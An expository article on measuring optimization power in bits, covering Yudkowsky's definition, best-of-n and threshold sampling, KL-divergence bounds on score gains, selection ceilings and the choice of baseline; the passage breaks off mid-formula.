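# Measuring optimization power in bits: sampling models and how well they fit real optimizers

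## Counting optimization in bits

Optimization power measures how much better an outcome is than chance would have produced. Its unit is the bit, as in information theory. An outcome carries one bit of optimization if a random draw would do at least as well half the time, and each further bit halves that probability. Two bits therefore correspond to a probability of one in four, and ten bits to one in 1,024.

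Optimization here means any process that moves a system up some ranking of its possible states. The process doesn't need a mind or a written goal. In *Introduction to optimization*, Altair (2023) gives a crater as an example, because space probes that land anywhere on its slopes end up near the bottom. Evolution, engineers, and the numerical routines that train neural networks also qualify.

### The definition

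Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory and risks of artificial intelligence, proposed measuring optimization in bits in two blog posts from autumn 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. His example was a Toyota Corolla. The car has very roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them produce a vehicle of any kind. Someone trying arrangements at random, at any physically possible speed, would wait many times the age of the universe for one with wheels. Even reshuffling the parts in the air conditioner nearly always gives a worse car. Some arrangements are faster and safer cars, so the Corolla is not optimal, but it is heavily optimized because such a small fraction of the arrangements are as good or better.

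Calculating optimization power requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a way to determine what share of the space a set of outcomes fills. Counting works for a finite space, but a continuous one requires a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of outcomes a size. Yudkowsky defines optimization power as minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the space that ranks at least as high as the outcome achieved.

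*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with probabilities, which handles finite and infinite spaces alike. Let *P* be the baseline distribution: the probabilities of the various outcomes if no optimization took place. (Other writers call it the reference or default distribution.) Then the power behind an outcome *x* is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(y \succeq x),$$

where *y* is a random draw from the baseline and the curved sign means "ranks at least as high as". Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the process reaches the second best. Two outcomes of the eight are at least that good, itself included. The share is a quarter, and the result carries 2 bits.

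| Outcome reached | Baseline chance of doing as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4/8 | 1 |
| Fifth | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

The steps are uneven. Moving from the second-best state to the best adds a whole bit, while moving from the worst to the second-worst adds about a fifth of a bit. Because the scale has no negative values, a state drawn at random from the eight averages about 1.1 bits, not zero. Altair was uneasy about this, since an average state ought to count as unoptimized, and he expected differences to be more useful than absolute values. If a system goes from the fourth-best state to the second-best, the share of states at least as good shrinks from a half to a quarter, so the process has added one bit wherever one puts the zero.

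Ties lower the number of bits, because the count depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Altair's example ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads has a probability of 1/8, so it scores 3 bits. Two heads can occur in three equally good orders. Together with three heads, these make up half of the possible results, so each of them scores 1 bit. When an action's result is uncertain, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits over its possible outcomes.

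### What the number is for

Yudkowsky read the number as a degree of surprise: how unexpected the result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was around. A solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match has 19.9 bits, in the arithmetic of the wiki entry *Optimization* (2024) on the forum LessWrong. (Saying what the world would look like "without the optimizer" is harder than it sounds, as Altair (2012) found in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*.)

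On this reading, a high count is evidence that an optimizer was at work. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer if every optimizer one might plausibly meet would reach at least 100 bits, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct because Bayesian updating needs the probability of the result under both hypotheses, and the bit count gives only the probability of doing at least that well by chance.

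The definition deliberately depends only on the outcome of a process. Yudkowsky observed in *Optimization* that someone playing chess against IBM's Deep Blue can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win, but can predict almost nothing about the moves. The concept of optimization is useful when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it.

He did not expect anyone to calculate the number of bits for the Corolla. He wrote that outside small formal domains, exact measurement is as impossible as exact Bayesian updating, and he offered the count as an ideal that practical methods approximate. Most statements like "this took so many bits" are therefore estimates or figures of speech.

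The formula has no term for the time or energy a process used, or for the number of candidates it examined. One reader complained that exhaustive search usually scores best by this standard. Yudkowsky treated resources separately, dividing optimization power by the resources used to get something closer to what he meant by intelligence. Another reader compared a program that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest of many peaks. If both summits are equally rare, both programs earn the same number of bits, though the second task seems to require a better optimizer. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was thinking of how much effort something takes, whereas he was only adding up a measure over outcomes and had no particular search method in mind.

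A third exchange under the post shows a wide gap between bits and difficulty. Exactly two strings of ten million binary digits have no two equal neighbours, so producing one carries 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more strings of that length play as a pleasant song when a computer reads them as an MP3 file, so producing one of those carries fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code print an alternating string, and the song is much harder to produce. Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string really would be harder to find for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each was accepted, so the bits do track difficulty for that kind of blind search.

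### Bits as random draws

Blind guessing is also a convenient model of how optimization happens. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that when he thought about optimizing for some quantity, he often pictured drawing points until one had a large value, or drawing a fixed number of points and keeping the best. He might then say "*n* bits of optimization" to mean 2^*n* draws. Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, quotes the passage and remarks on how similar the picture is to Yudkowsky's.

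The score is the quantity that an optimizer tries to increase. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* independent candidates from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. Threshold sampling draws candidates until one's score passes a fixed level. Sampling relates to Yudkowsky's formula because among 2^*k* independent draws, on average one falls in the best 2^−*k* of the baseline, so the best draw should have about *k* bits. Sampling also gives the number of draws needed, which the formula leaves out. Ten bits take about a thousand draws, twenty bits take about a million, and each additional bit doubles the number.

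Often the score only stands in for what one cares about. In an article on the mathematics of this problem, OpenAI gives the example of a language model whose answers should be helpful. People are slow to judge answers because they have to read them carefully, so the company trains a second model to predict their judgments and optimizes the prediction instead. The prediction is a proxy for the true objective, helpfulness. Goodhart's law, originally a remark about economics, is the warning that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

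The same article counts optimization in a second way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. An optimizer that runs many times produces a whole distribution of outcomes, *Q*, and the KL divergence expresses how far *Q* has moved from the baseline *P*:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

We take the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimizer has made each outcome, then average over the outcomes it produces. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Research on language models relies heavily on this quantity. For instance, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses it to analyse how best-of-*n* sampling behaves when the proxy is faulty.

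For threshold sampling, the sum reduces to a single logarithm. Suppose one draws from the eight outcomes until one of the top two appears. The probability of each of those two rises from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four. The base-2 logarithm of four is 2 for both outcomes, so the divergence is 2 bits. In general, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the baseline probability of the accepted region. This is the expression in Yudkowsky's definition, with the accepted region in place of "at least as good as *x*".

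Still, the two counts differ. In the example above, the process lands on the best outcome (3 bits) half the time and on the second best (2 bits) half the time, so its average optimization power is 2.5 bits, while its divergence is 2 bits. The gap is larger for a process that draws until it hits one of the *worst* two outcomes. Its divergence is again 2 bits, because KL divergence measures any shift in the distribution, regardless of how the outcomes are ranked, but its average optimization power is about 0.1 bits.

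### A measure and a model

Garrabrant used sampling as a shorthand but thought it "not a very good proxy for what most forms of optimization look like". He had in mind local search, meaning any method that picks its next candidate near its current one. Hill climbing, the simplest kind, tries a small change, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all training of neural networks, calculates the change instead of guessing it. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, takes a step along it, and repeats from the new point until some stopping rule applies. (The name comes from problems where one lowers an error. Raising a score is the same procedure with the sign reversed.) Manheim commented that gradient descent is itself a much better model of gradient descent optimization than sampling is.

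Sampling does not use earlier results. The five-hundredth draw comes from the same distribution as the first, whatever the earlier draws produced. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) puts a one-pass filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects the rest, at the simple end of the processes that choose among explicit options. He argues that such a filter can optimize only a limited amount because it has a single round, and that natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats over many rounds.

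Finding a 300-bit result by random sampling would take about 2^300 draws, or 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Familiar things can reach 300 bits. In Yudkowsky's example, a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters would come nowhere near a play as good as Shakespeare's. Something other than shuffling letters produced such plays, but the formula still applies to them.

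The phrase "bits of optimization" conflates a measure with a model. Yudkowsky's formula is a measure that assigns a number to a result, given an ordering and a baseline, without describing how the result came about. Best-of-*n* sampling is a model of that process. The measure can still make sense if the model is wrong. A commenter under Manheim's post took this position, saying that the definition "still basically makes sense as a measure of optimization power" but that the picture of random search that inspired it does not.

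Manheim was more doubtful about the measure, at least in practice, because gradient descent never ranks the whole space. It compares points in one neighbourhood in fine detail and may miss a much better region elsewhere. This is true and makes the count hard to estimate, but the definition does not require the optimizer to rank anything. Whoever does the measuring supplies the ordering and the baseline. Manheim accepted in his reply that the definition is correct in theory.

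If the sampling model fails, we can no longer use the number of bits to infer how many times an optimizer evaluated the score, or what the winning candidate is like apart from its score. Sampling takes roughly 2^*k* evaluations to reach *k* bits, but a method that learns from its earlier candidates may need far fewer. Threshold sampling also returns a typical member of the baseline's top slice. Suppose nine in ten of the rocket designs that would score this high by chance also fly. Then a design found by sampling flies nine times in ten. A method that climbs to the same score by small steps could produce duds far more often, or almost never, with the same optimization power. Garrabrant suspected that this difference might matter a great deal when the score is only a proxy, and proposed an experiment to find out.

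Garrabrant also allowed that sampling might model many kinds of optimization well enough that one could convert any optimizer into an equivalent number of bits and compare it with any other. The measure alone always permits this conversion in principle, since one can work out the baseline chance of matching the optimizer's result. But the number of bits then measures only how rare the result is. For the conversion to be as useful as Garrabrant hoped, at least some of what holds for the best of 2^*k* random draws would also have to hold for a *k*-bit result of gradient descent or evolution.

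## How many bits best-of-n sampling buys

We can analyse best-of-*n* sampling exactly, and so check the rule of thumb that 2^*k* draws provide *k* bits of optimization. The rule is roughly right, but three sensible ways of counting bits give three different answers. None of them determines how much the score rises, which depends on the baseline distribution of scores.

### The distribution of the winner

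Let *F*(*s*) be the probability that a single draw from the baseline scores at most *s*. The best of *n* draws scores at most *s* only when all of them do. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{best of } n \le s) = F(s)^n.$$

A score *s* has rank *u* = *F*(*s*), the share of the baseline that scores no higher. If ties never occur, the rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the score measures. The highest rank among *n* draws has density *nu*^(*n*−1), which is concentrated near 1 when *n* is large.

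The winner's average rank is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 1,024/1,025 for 1,024 draws. This is also its chance of outscoring one further draw, since each of the *n* + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. Language model researchers call this chance the win rate.

Individual runs vary a good deal around this average. The chance that none of 1,024 draws lands in the top 1/1,024 of the baseline is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, so a nominally 10-bit search gives less than 10 bits about 37% of the time. It gives 13 bits or more about 12% of the time.

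### Three counts of the same search

The simplest count is log₂ *n*, which is exactly 10 for 1,024 draws. It measures effort and makes no reference to the outcome.

A second way to count is to apply Yudkowsky's definition to each winner and average the results. A fraction 1 − *u* of the baseline lies above a draw of rank *u*, so the draw's optimization power in nats is −ln(1 − *u*). For a single draw, the chance that this number exceeds *t* is *e*^(−*t*), so it is an exponential random variable with mean 1. The optimization power of the best-of-*n* winner is the largest of *n* such numbers.

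To find the average of the largest, imagine *n* atoms and wait for the last one to decay. The first decay takes 1/*n* on average. The surviving atoms have no memory of how long they have lasted, so the next decay takes another 1/(*n* − 1), and so on until one atom is left, which takes 1. The total is the harmonic number

$$H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

For 1,024 draws this is 7.51 nats. Dividing by ln 2 gives 10.83 bits.

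The third count is the KL divergence between the winner's distribution and the baseline. Best-of-*n* multiplies the baseline probability of an outcome of rank *u* by *nu*^(*n*−1), so the average log-ratio is

$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 1,024 draws, this comes to 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same formula by reducing the problem to the maximum of *n* exponential variables.

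| Draws | log₂ *n* | Average optimization power (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.01 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.86 | 3.60 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.83 | 8.56 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 20.83 | 18.56 |

For large *n*, average optimization power is about 0.83 bits above log₂ *n*, because very lucky runs pull the average up. KL divergence is about 1.44 bits below log₂ *n*, because sampling makes the very best outcomes *n* times as likely, but many winners are slightly worse outcomes whose probability rises by a smaller factor.

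A two-bit disagreement between the counts hardly matters for a 20-bit search, but with four draws the highest count is more than three times the lowest. A single unselected draw averages 1.44 bits of optimization power, while the other two counts are zero.

All three grow logarithmically with *n*. The winner's average optimization power is the harmonic number *H*ₙ in nats, so the *n*th draw raises it by *H*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋₁ = 1/*n* nat. That draw has a 1/*n* chance of being the new best, and when it is, it beats the old record by one nat on average. The second draw therefore adds half a nat (0.72 bits) on average, and the thousandth adds a thousandth of a nat.

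OpenAI calls this logarithmic growth the main limitation of best-of-*n* and considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. It calculates that reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws.

### Stopping at a threshold

Threshold sampling has no fixed number of draws. If a share *p* of the baseline passes the threshold, the search takes 1/*p* draws on average, though an unlucky search can take several times as many. The KL divergence is exactly −log *p*, as in the earlier example with eight outcomes.

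With *p* = 1/1,024, threshold sampling uses 1,024 draws on average and has a KL divergence of exactly 10 bits. Its average optimization power is 11.44 bits, because accepted candidates are on average one nat (1.44 bits) beyond the threshold. Both figures are higher than those for best-of-1,024, which uses the same number of draws on average.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compared threshold sampling with best-of-*n* by win rate. By their formulas, threshold sampling at *p* = 1/1,024 loses to a fresh draw once in 2,048 tries, while best-of-1,024 loses once in 1,025. But best-of-*n* has the higher win rate when the KL divergence is held fixed instead of the number of draws. To match the 8.56 bits of best-of-1,024, the threshold has to admit about one candidate in 377, and the accepted candidate then loses to a fresh draw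 about once in 754 tries. Which method is more efficient therefore depends on whether the main constraint is the number of draws or the divergence from the baseline.

Beirami and colleagues also showed how to estimate the KL divergence of threshold sampling without knowing *p*. If the search first succeeds on draw *M*, the harmonic number *H*ₘ₋₁ is an unbiased estimate in nats. *H*ₘ₋₁ includes the term 1/*k* only if the first *k* draws all fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its expected value is the sum of (1 − *p*)^*k*/*k* over all *k* ≥ 1, which equals −ln *p*.

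### When the same output keeps coming up

The formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* assumes that ranks vary continuously. OpenAI's article gives it for baselines in which no single outcome has a positive probability. But a language model produces finite strings of text, and each possible string has a positive probability. Many papers on language models nevertheless treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

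Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-*n* returns the bad one only if every draw is bad, which has probability 2^(−*n*). The KL divergence in bits is

$$D = 1 - h\!\left(2^{-n}\right),$$

where *h*(*q*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence never exceeds 1 bit. With ten draws it is already 0.99 bits, while the usual formula gives 2.02. With 1,024 draws the formula gives 8.56 bits, and the true value has barely moved.

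This limit makes sense because the optimizer can at best return the good output every time, and that output had a baseline probability of one half. Average optimization power has the same limit here, since a baseline draw would match even a perfect result half the time. Only log₂ *n* keeps rising, because it also counts draws that no longer change the result.

The same levelling-off happens in larger spaces once the draws almost always include the best output. With *L* equally likely outputs, the divergence flattens when *n* approaches *L*. It can also flatten and then rise again, as in one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, which has five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence flattens near 2 bits, then climbs towards 13.3 bits once *n* reaches the thousands and the rare output starts to appear.

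The formula is accurate when the draws are unlikely to contain repeats. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats, so the error is small when *n*²δ is much smaller than 1. For 1,024 draws, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if every output has a probability below about 1 in 21 million.

Long, open-ended answers can meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts like "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was already far off at about 20 draws. Because of this error, published graphs that plot score against the formula overstate how far best-of-*n* moved from the baseline, so the real trade-off between score and distance was at least as good as it looked.

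### From bits to score

We cannot infer the winner's score from ranks alone. A 10-bit search may raise the score only slightly or multiply it by thirty.

The normal distribution is the usual starting point, since a score that sums many small independent contributions is approximately normal. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the expected maximum of *n* normal draws has no exact general formula. For draws with standard deviation σ, it is at most σ√(2 ln *n*) above the mean and grows at that rate when *n* is large.

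This bound is loose at practical sample sizes. For ten draws it is 2.15σ, while the true average is 1.54σ. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a much closer approximation, (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴σ, for samples of up to 100 million. It puts the best of 1,024 draws 3.25σ above the mean and the best of about a million 4.88σ above it, so the second ten bits add only half as much as the first ten.

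More generally, if the score is normal under the baseline *P* with standard deviation σ, any optimizer whose output distribution *Q* has a KL divergence of *K* nats from *P* can raise the mean score by at most σ√(2*K*).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this in a few lines. A version of the argument starts by reweighting the baseline. For any positive number *t*, multiply the probability of each outcome by the exponential of *t* times its score *S*, and rescale so that the total is 1:

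$$P_t(x) = \frac{P(x)\,e^{tS(x)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{tS}\right].$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_t) = D(Q\,\|\,P) - t\,\mathbb{E}_Q[S] + \ln Z_t.$$

The left side cannot be negative, so *t* times the optimizer's mean score is at most *K* + ln *Z*ₜ. For a normal score with mean μ, ln *Z*ₜ equals *t*μ + *t*²σ²/2. Subtracting *t*μ and dividing by *t* leaves

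$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive *t*. The right side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

Best-of-1,024 has *K* = 5.93 nats, which allows a gain of 3.44σ. It achieves 3.25σ, about 94% of the limit.

The proof doesn't depend on how the optimizer works, so the same limit applies to reinforcement learning, gradient descent and a human engineer, as long as we know *K* and the scores are normal under the baseline. Mroueh calls this limit an "information theoretic barrier" because a better algorithm cannot exceed it. But an optimizer that doesn't sample may have a very large *K*. If it always returns the same point of a continuous space, *K* is infinite and the bound no longer limits the score.

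### Bounded and heavy-tailed scores

The proof uses the normal distribution only to calculate ln *Z*ₜ, so it also holds for any score whose ln *Z*ₜ is no larger. Statisticians call such scores sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. Every bounded score is sub-Gaussian. If scores run from 0 to *R*, the gain is at most *R*√(*K*/2), the form that appears in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

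When scores are bounded, the maximum possible score is often what limits improvement. If the score is uniform between 0 and 1, the best of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1). That average is about 0.999 after 1,024 draws, and another 1,024 draws add only about 0.0005. Each doubling of *n* still adds about one bit, but each added bit only halves the remaining distance to 1.

Heavier tails have the opposite effect. If scores are exponentially distributed, the best score grows in proportion to *H*ₙ, so each extra bit adds the same amount. If the chance of exceeding *s* falls only as 1/*s*², every two extra bits double the best score.

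| Score under the baseline | Mean best of 1,024 | Mean best of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal, mean 0 and σ = 1 | 3.25 | 4.88 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding *s* is 1/*s*² for *s* ≥ 1 | 57 | 1,800 |

Under the power law, an optimizer can have an arbitrarily high mean score while its KL divergence from the baseline stays arbitrarily small. The baseline exceeds a very high score *s* with probability 1/*s*². Suppose an optimizer behaves exactly like the baseline except that, with probability 1/√*s*, it picks an outcome above *s*. Its mean score rises by at least about √*s*, but its KL divergence is only about 1.5 ln *s*/√*s*, which shrinks towards zero as *s* grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* considers the case in which these extreme scores are errors in a proxy.

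### How close sampling comes to the optimum

The reweighting that produces *P*ₜ in the proof is itself an optimization method, called exponential tilting. If *Q* equals *P*ₜ, the left side of the identity is zero and the inequality becomes an equality, so *P*ₜ reaches the highest possible mean score for its KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that *P*ₜ is the only distribution that does so. *P*ₜ is also the target of the reinforcement learning that companies use on language models when they reward high scores and penalize KL divergence from the original model.

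Tilting a normal score shifts the bell curve upward without changing its width. Best-of-1,024 produces a narrower distribution, with a standard deviation of about 0.35σ instead of σ. The two are still close by most measures. At equal KL divergence from the baseline, best-of-*n* achieves 91% of the gain from tilting when *n* is two and 96% when *n* is a million. The divergence from best-of-1,024 to the matching tilted distribution is about 0.7 nats, or one bit.

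Best-of-*n* falls short of tilting because it uses only the order of the scores. Tilting also uses their size, so it can produce ordinary candidates most of the time in exchange for an occasional outstanding one. The factor *nu*^(*n*−1) can be written as an exponential tilt too, but of the logarithm of the rank instead of the score. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) make this connection in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* and conclude that best-of-*n* has essentially the best possible win rate for its KL divergence. Best-of-*n* therefore loses almost nothing if the only goal is to beat a typical baseline output. For the average score, however, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes it as statistically suboptimal.

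*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, among continuous scores, best-of-*n* and tilting coincide exactly for only one family, in which scores have a hard upper limit and become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. The logarithm of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is distributed this way. Ordinary scores don't follow this distribution exactly, so in general the match is approximate.

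The match between best-of-*n* and tilting improves for long outputs. Yang and colleagues consider a text of *m* independent tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, whose total score is the sum of the tokens' scores. If the number of draws grows as *e*^(*m*δ), where δ is the KL budget per token, the two methods have nearly the same average score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to texts in which each token depends on the recent ones, and show that the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by the length, goes to zero as the text gets longer.

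The approximation can be good well before that limit. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, with ten tokens and a vocabulary of three, three draws produce average token frequencies very close to those of the tilted model. But the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the length of the text. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 100-token answer takes *e*^10, or about 22,000, draws, and a 200-token answer takes about 485 million.

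Sampling can also approximate tilting directly. Soft best-of-*n* draws *n* candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. If the strength of this preference is fixed, the distribution of picks approaches the tilted distribution as *n* grows. A 2025 result guarantees that the mean score falls short of the tilted distribution's by at most order 1/*n*. For *ExpBoN* (2026), a version that uses exponential noise, the shortfall shrinks exponentially in *n* when the tilt is fixed.

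### Wanting many things at once

Because bits grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples, selection becomes much harder when a candidate has to be good in several independent ways. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment theory, uses hiring to argue this in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*. Each independent test that half the population passes adds one bit and doubles the number of people one has to examine.

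Selecting the best person from the world's population, at most about ten billion people, provides about 33 bits of optimization. If we select for a single normally distributed skill, we should expect the best person to be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. If we divide the bits equally among ten independent skills, each gets 3.3 bits, and we should expect just one person on Earth to be in the top tenth for all ten. If we require the top 1/32 instead, which is 5 bits per skill, the expected number of people who qualify is about nine for six skills and 0.3 for seven.

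Wentworth gives the example of a project to engineer a manticore, a mythical beast, for which he would want perhaps 20 bits of skill in the relevant biology alone. About 9,500 people in the world would meet that requirement. Among them, the project still has to find people who communicate well and think quantitatively.

Real skills are correlated, so the combinations are more common than this arithmetic would predict. Wentworth accepts this but argues that the growth remains exponential unless the correlations rise quickly as skills are added. That seems right for skills as different as embryology and clear writing. It is less obvious for closely related skills, where one underlying ability may account for much of the performance on all of them.

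He contrasts selection with training, where learning two independent skills takes roughly as long as learning one and then the other. The effort of training therefore grows linearly with the number of skills, while the effort of selection grows exponentially. But training has to work, and he thinks most schools and companies are bad at it. One reason he suggests is that systematic training needs a test of whether it is working, and anyone with a good test can use it to select people instead. Selection probably takes less effort than training when only a few bits are needed.

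The ceiling applies only when each candidate must be accepted or rejected as a whole. *The power of selection* analyzes choosing the parts separately and then combining them. Suppose a normal score is the sum of *k* independent, equally variable parts. Combining the best of *n* draws for each part lands, on average, √*k* times as far above the mean as taking the best of *n* complete candidates. With ten parts and 100 draws of each, the result averages 7.9σ above the mean, compared with 3.2σ for the best of 1,000 complete candidates.

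Randomly sampling whole candidates would do as well as 7.9σ about once in 10^15 tries, so a thousand draws of parts have produced a result worth about 50 bits. The article applies this to chromosomes, which one could in principle choose individually when assembling a genome. An employer can't combine the skills of different applicants this way without hiring several people.

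## How the baseline, the ordering and the coordinates change the count

Best-of-*n* sampling has a built-in baseline, the distribution that supplies the candidates. For a car, a chess program or a trained network, someone has to choose the baseline, the ordering and the measure. Reasonable people can choose differently, and the same result may measure almost no bits or a great many depending on their choices.

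### Compared with what?

Suppose a driver has to reach an airport through ten crossings, each with three ways to go, and only one sequence of turns leads there. If the baseline is a driver who picks every turn at random, who would arrive once in 59,049 trips on average, arriving counts as 15.8 bits of optimization. If the baseline is a local taxi driver who gets there 95 times in 100, arriving counts as 0.07 bits.

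People often use the second kind of baseline without noticing. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky wrote that a solution seems probable to anyone who finds it with no apparent effort, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. He thought many people in 2008 saw no progress in AI partly because they were comparing programs with what comes easily to a human. He also distinguished optimization power from impressiveness. A program that solves a thousand problems impresses people about as much as writing that one program does, but measured against random noise, each of the thousand solutions adds bits.

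Some measures use two reference points. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an agent 0 if it does no better than choosing actions uniformly at random and 1 if it does as well as its own capabilities allow. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will build a poor tower, but it can still score close to 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. To say that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley, we must already know what makes some outcomes hard to bring about, and that is close to what the count was supposed to measure.

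Demski has raised a related difficulty, which is that we must identify the optimizer before we can derive this baseline. A passenger who trusts the driver expects to reach the airport whichever turns the driver takes. To get the random-turn baseline from the passenger's beliefs, we have to remove the belief that the driver is competent and keep the beliefs about the streets. Demski concluded that the measure is better for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who wrote two critiques of the measure in 2012, noticed that a world containing the optimizer is never quite the same as a world without it, so we can say that both reach "the same outcome" only if we ignore some differences.

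The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also includes a partial answer. Suppose we give a messy room only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without a tidying robot. If the robot tidies it, that is 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't reduce the number, because the baseline describes the room without the robot. Anyone who dislikes counterfactuals can run an experiment with the robot in some trials and not in others. This works for small numbers of bits, but estimating a probability of 1 in 2,048 takes thousands of trials without the robot, and no experiment could estimate a probability of 2^−300.

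Another objection in that discussion involves two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first seems to carry vastly more bits. The usual reply, which is right, is that the count measures how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer, regardless of effort. But the size of the gap also depends on the baseline. If the buttons already exist and something is bound to press one of them at random, the best world has a probability of one half and carries 1 bit, while the taco carries none. The gap is enormous only against a baseline without such buttons, and then most of the bits come from whatever process built them.

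The count can also change when we add outcomes that nobody wants. Armstrong's example is a program that prints a non-negative whole number and prefers small ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits and all numbers are equally likely by default, printing 0 counts as 33 bits of optimization. With twenty digits it counts as 66 bits, although the task is no harder. For a process with many steps, we also have to decide whether to keep the original baseline or update it after each step.

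### Rank without size

Optimization power depends on how an outcome ranks, but not on how much better it is than the alternatives. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong objected that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A commenter answered that this is a fact about the problem. If solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99 and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter is right that the count is accurate here, but Armstrong's warning still applies to anyone who uses bits to judge how much is at stake.

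Ranks work even less well for gambles. Someone who wants more money and someone who wants a higher logarithm of money rank guaranteed amounts identically, but they will accept different gambles. To compare gambles we need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the better gamble has the higher average. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and carries 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average of 0.79 bits.

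For uncertain results, Yudkowsky suggested ranking plans by expected utility and asking what share of all possible plans would do at least as well. This still measures optimization in bits, but it requires a baseline over plans.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, tries to build utilities into the count directly. This is difficult because utility has no natural zero or unit. We can add a constant to every utility, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing the preferences. Altair had already run into this problem in 2012, when he tried to define optimization by how fast expected utility rises.

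They wanted the second-best of three outcomes to earn more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Their first formula replaces Yudkowsky's share of probability with a share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome:

$$\mathrm{OP}_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} P(y)\,\bigl(u(y)-u_{\min}\bigr)}{\sum_{y} P(y)\,\bigl(u(y)-u_{\min}\bigr)}.$$

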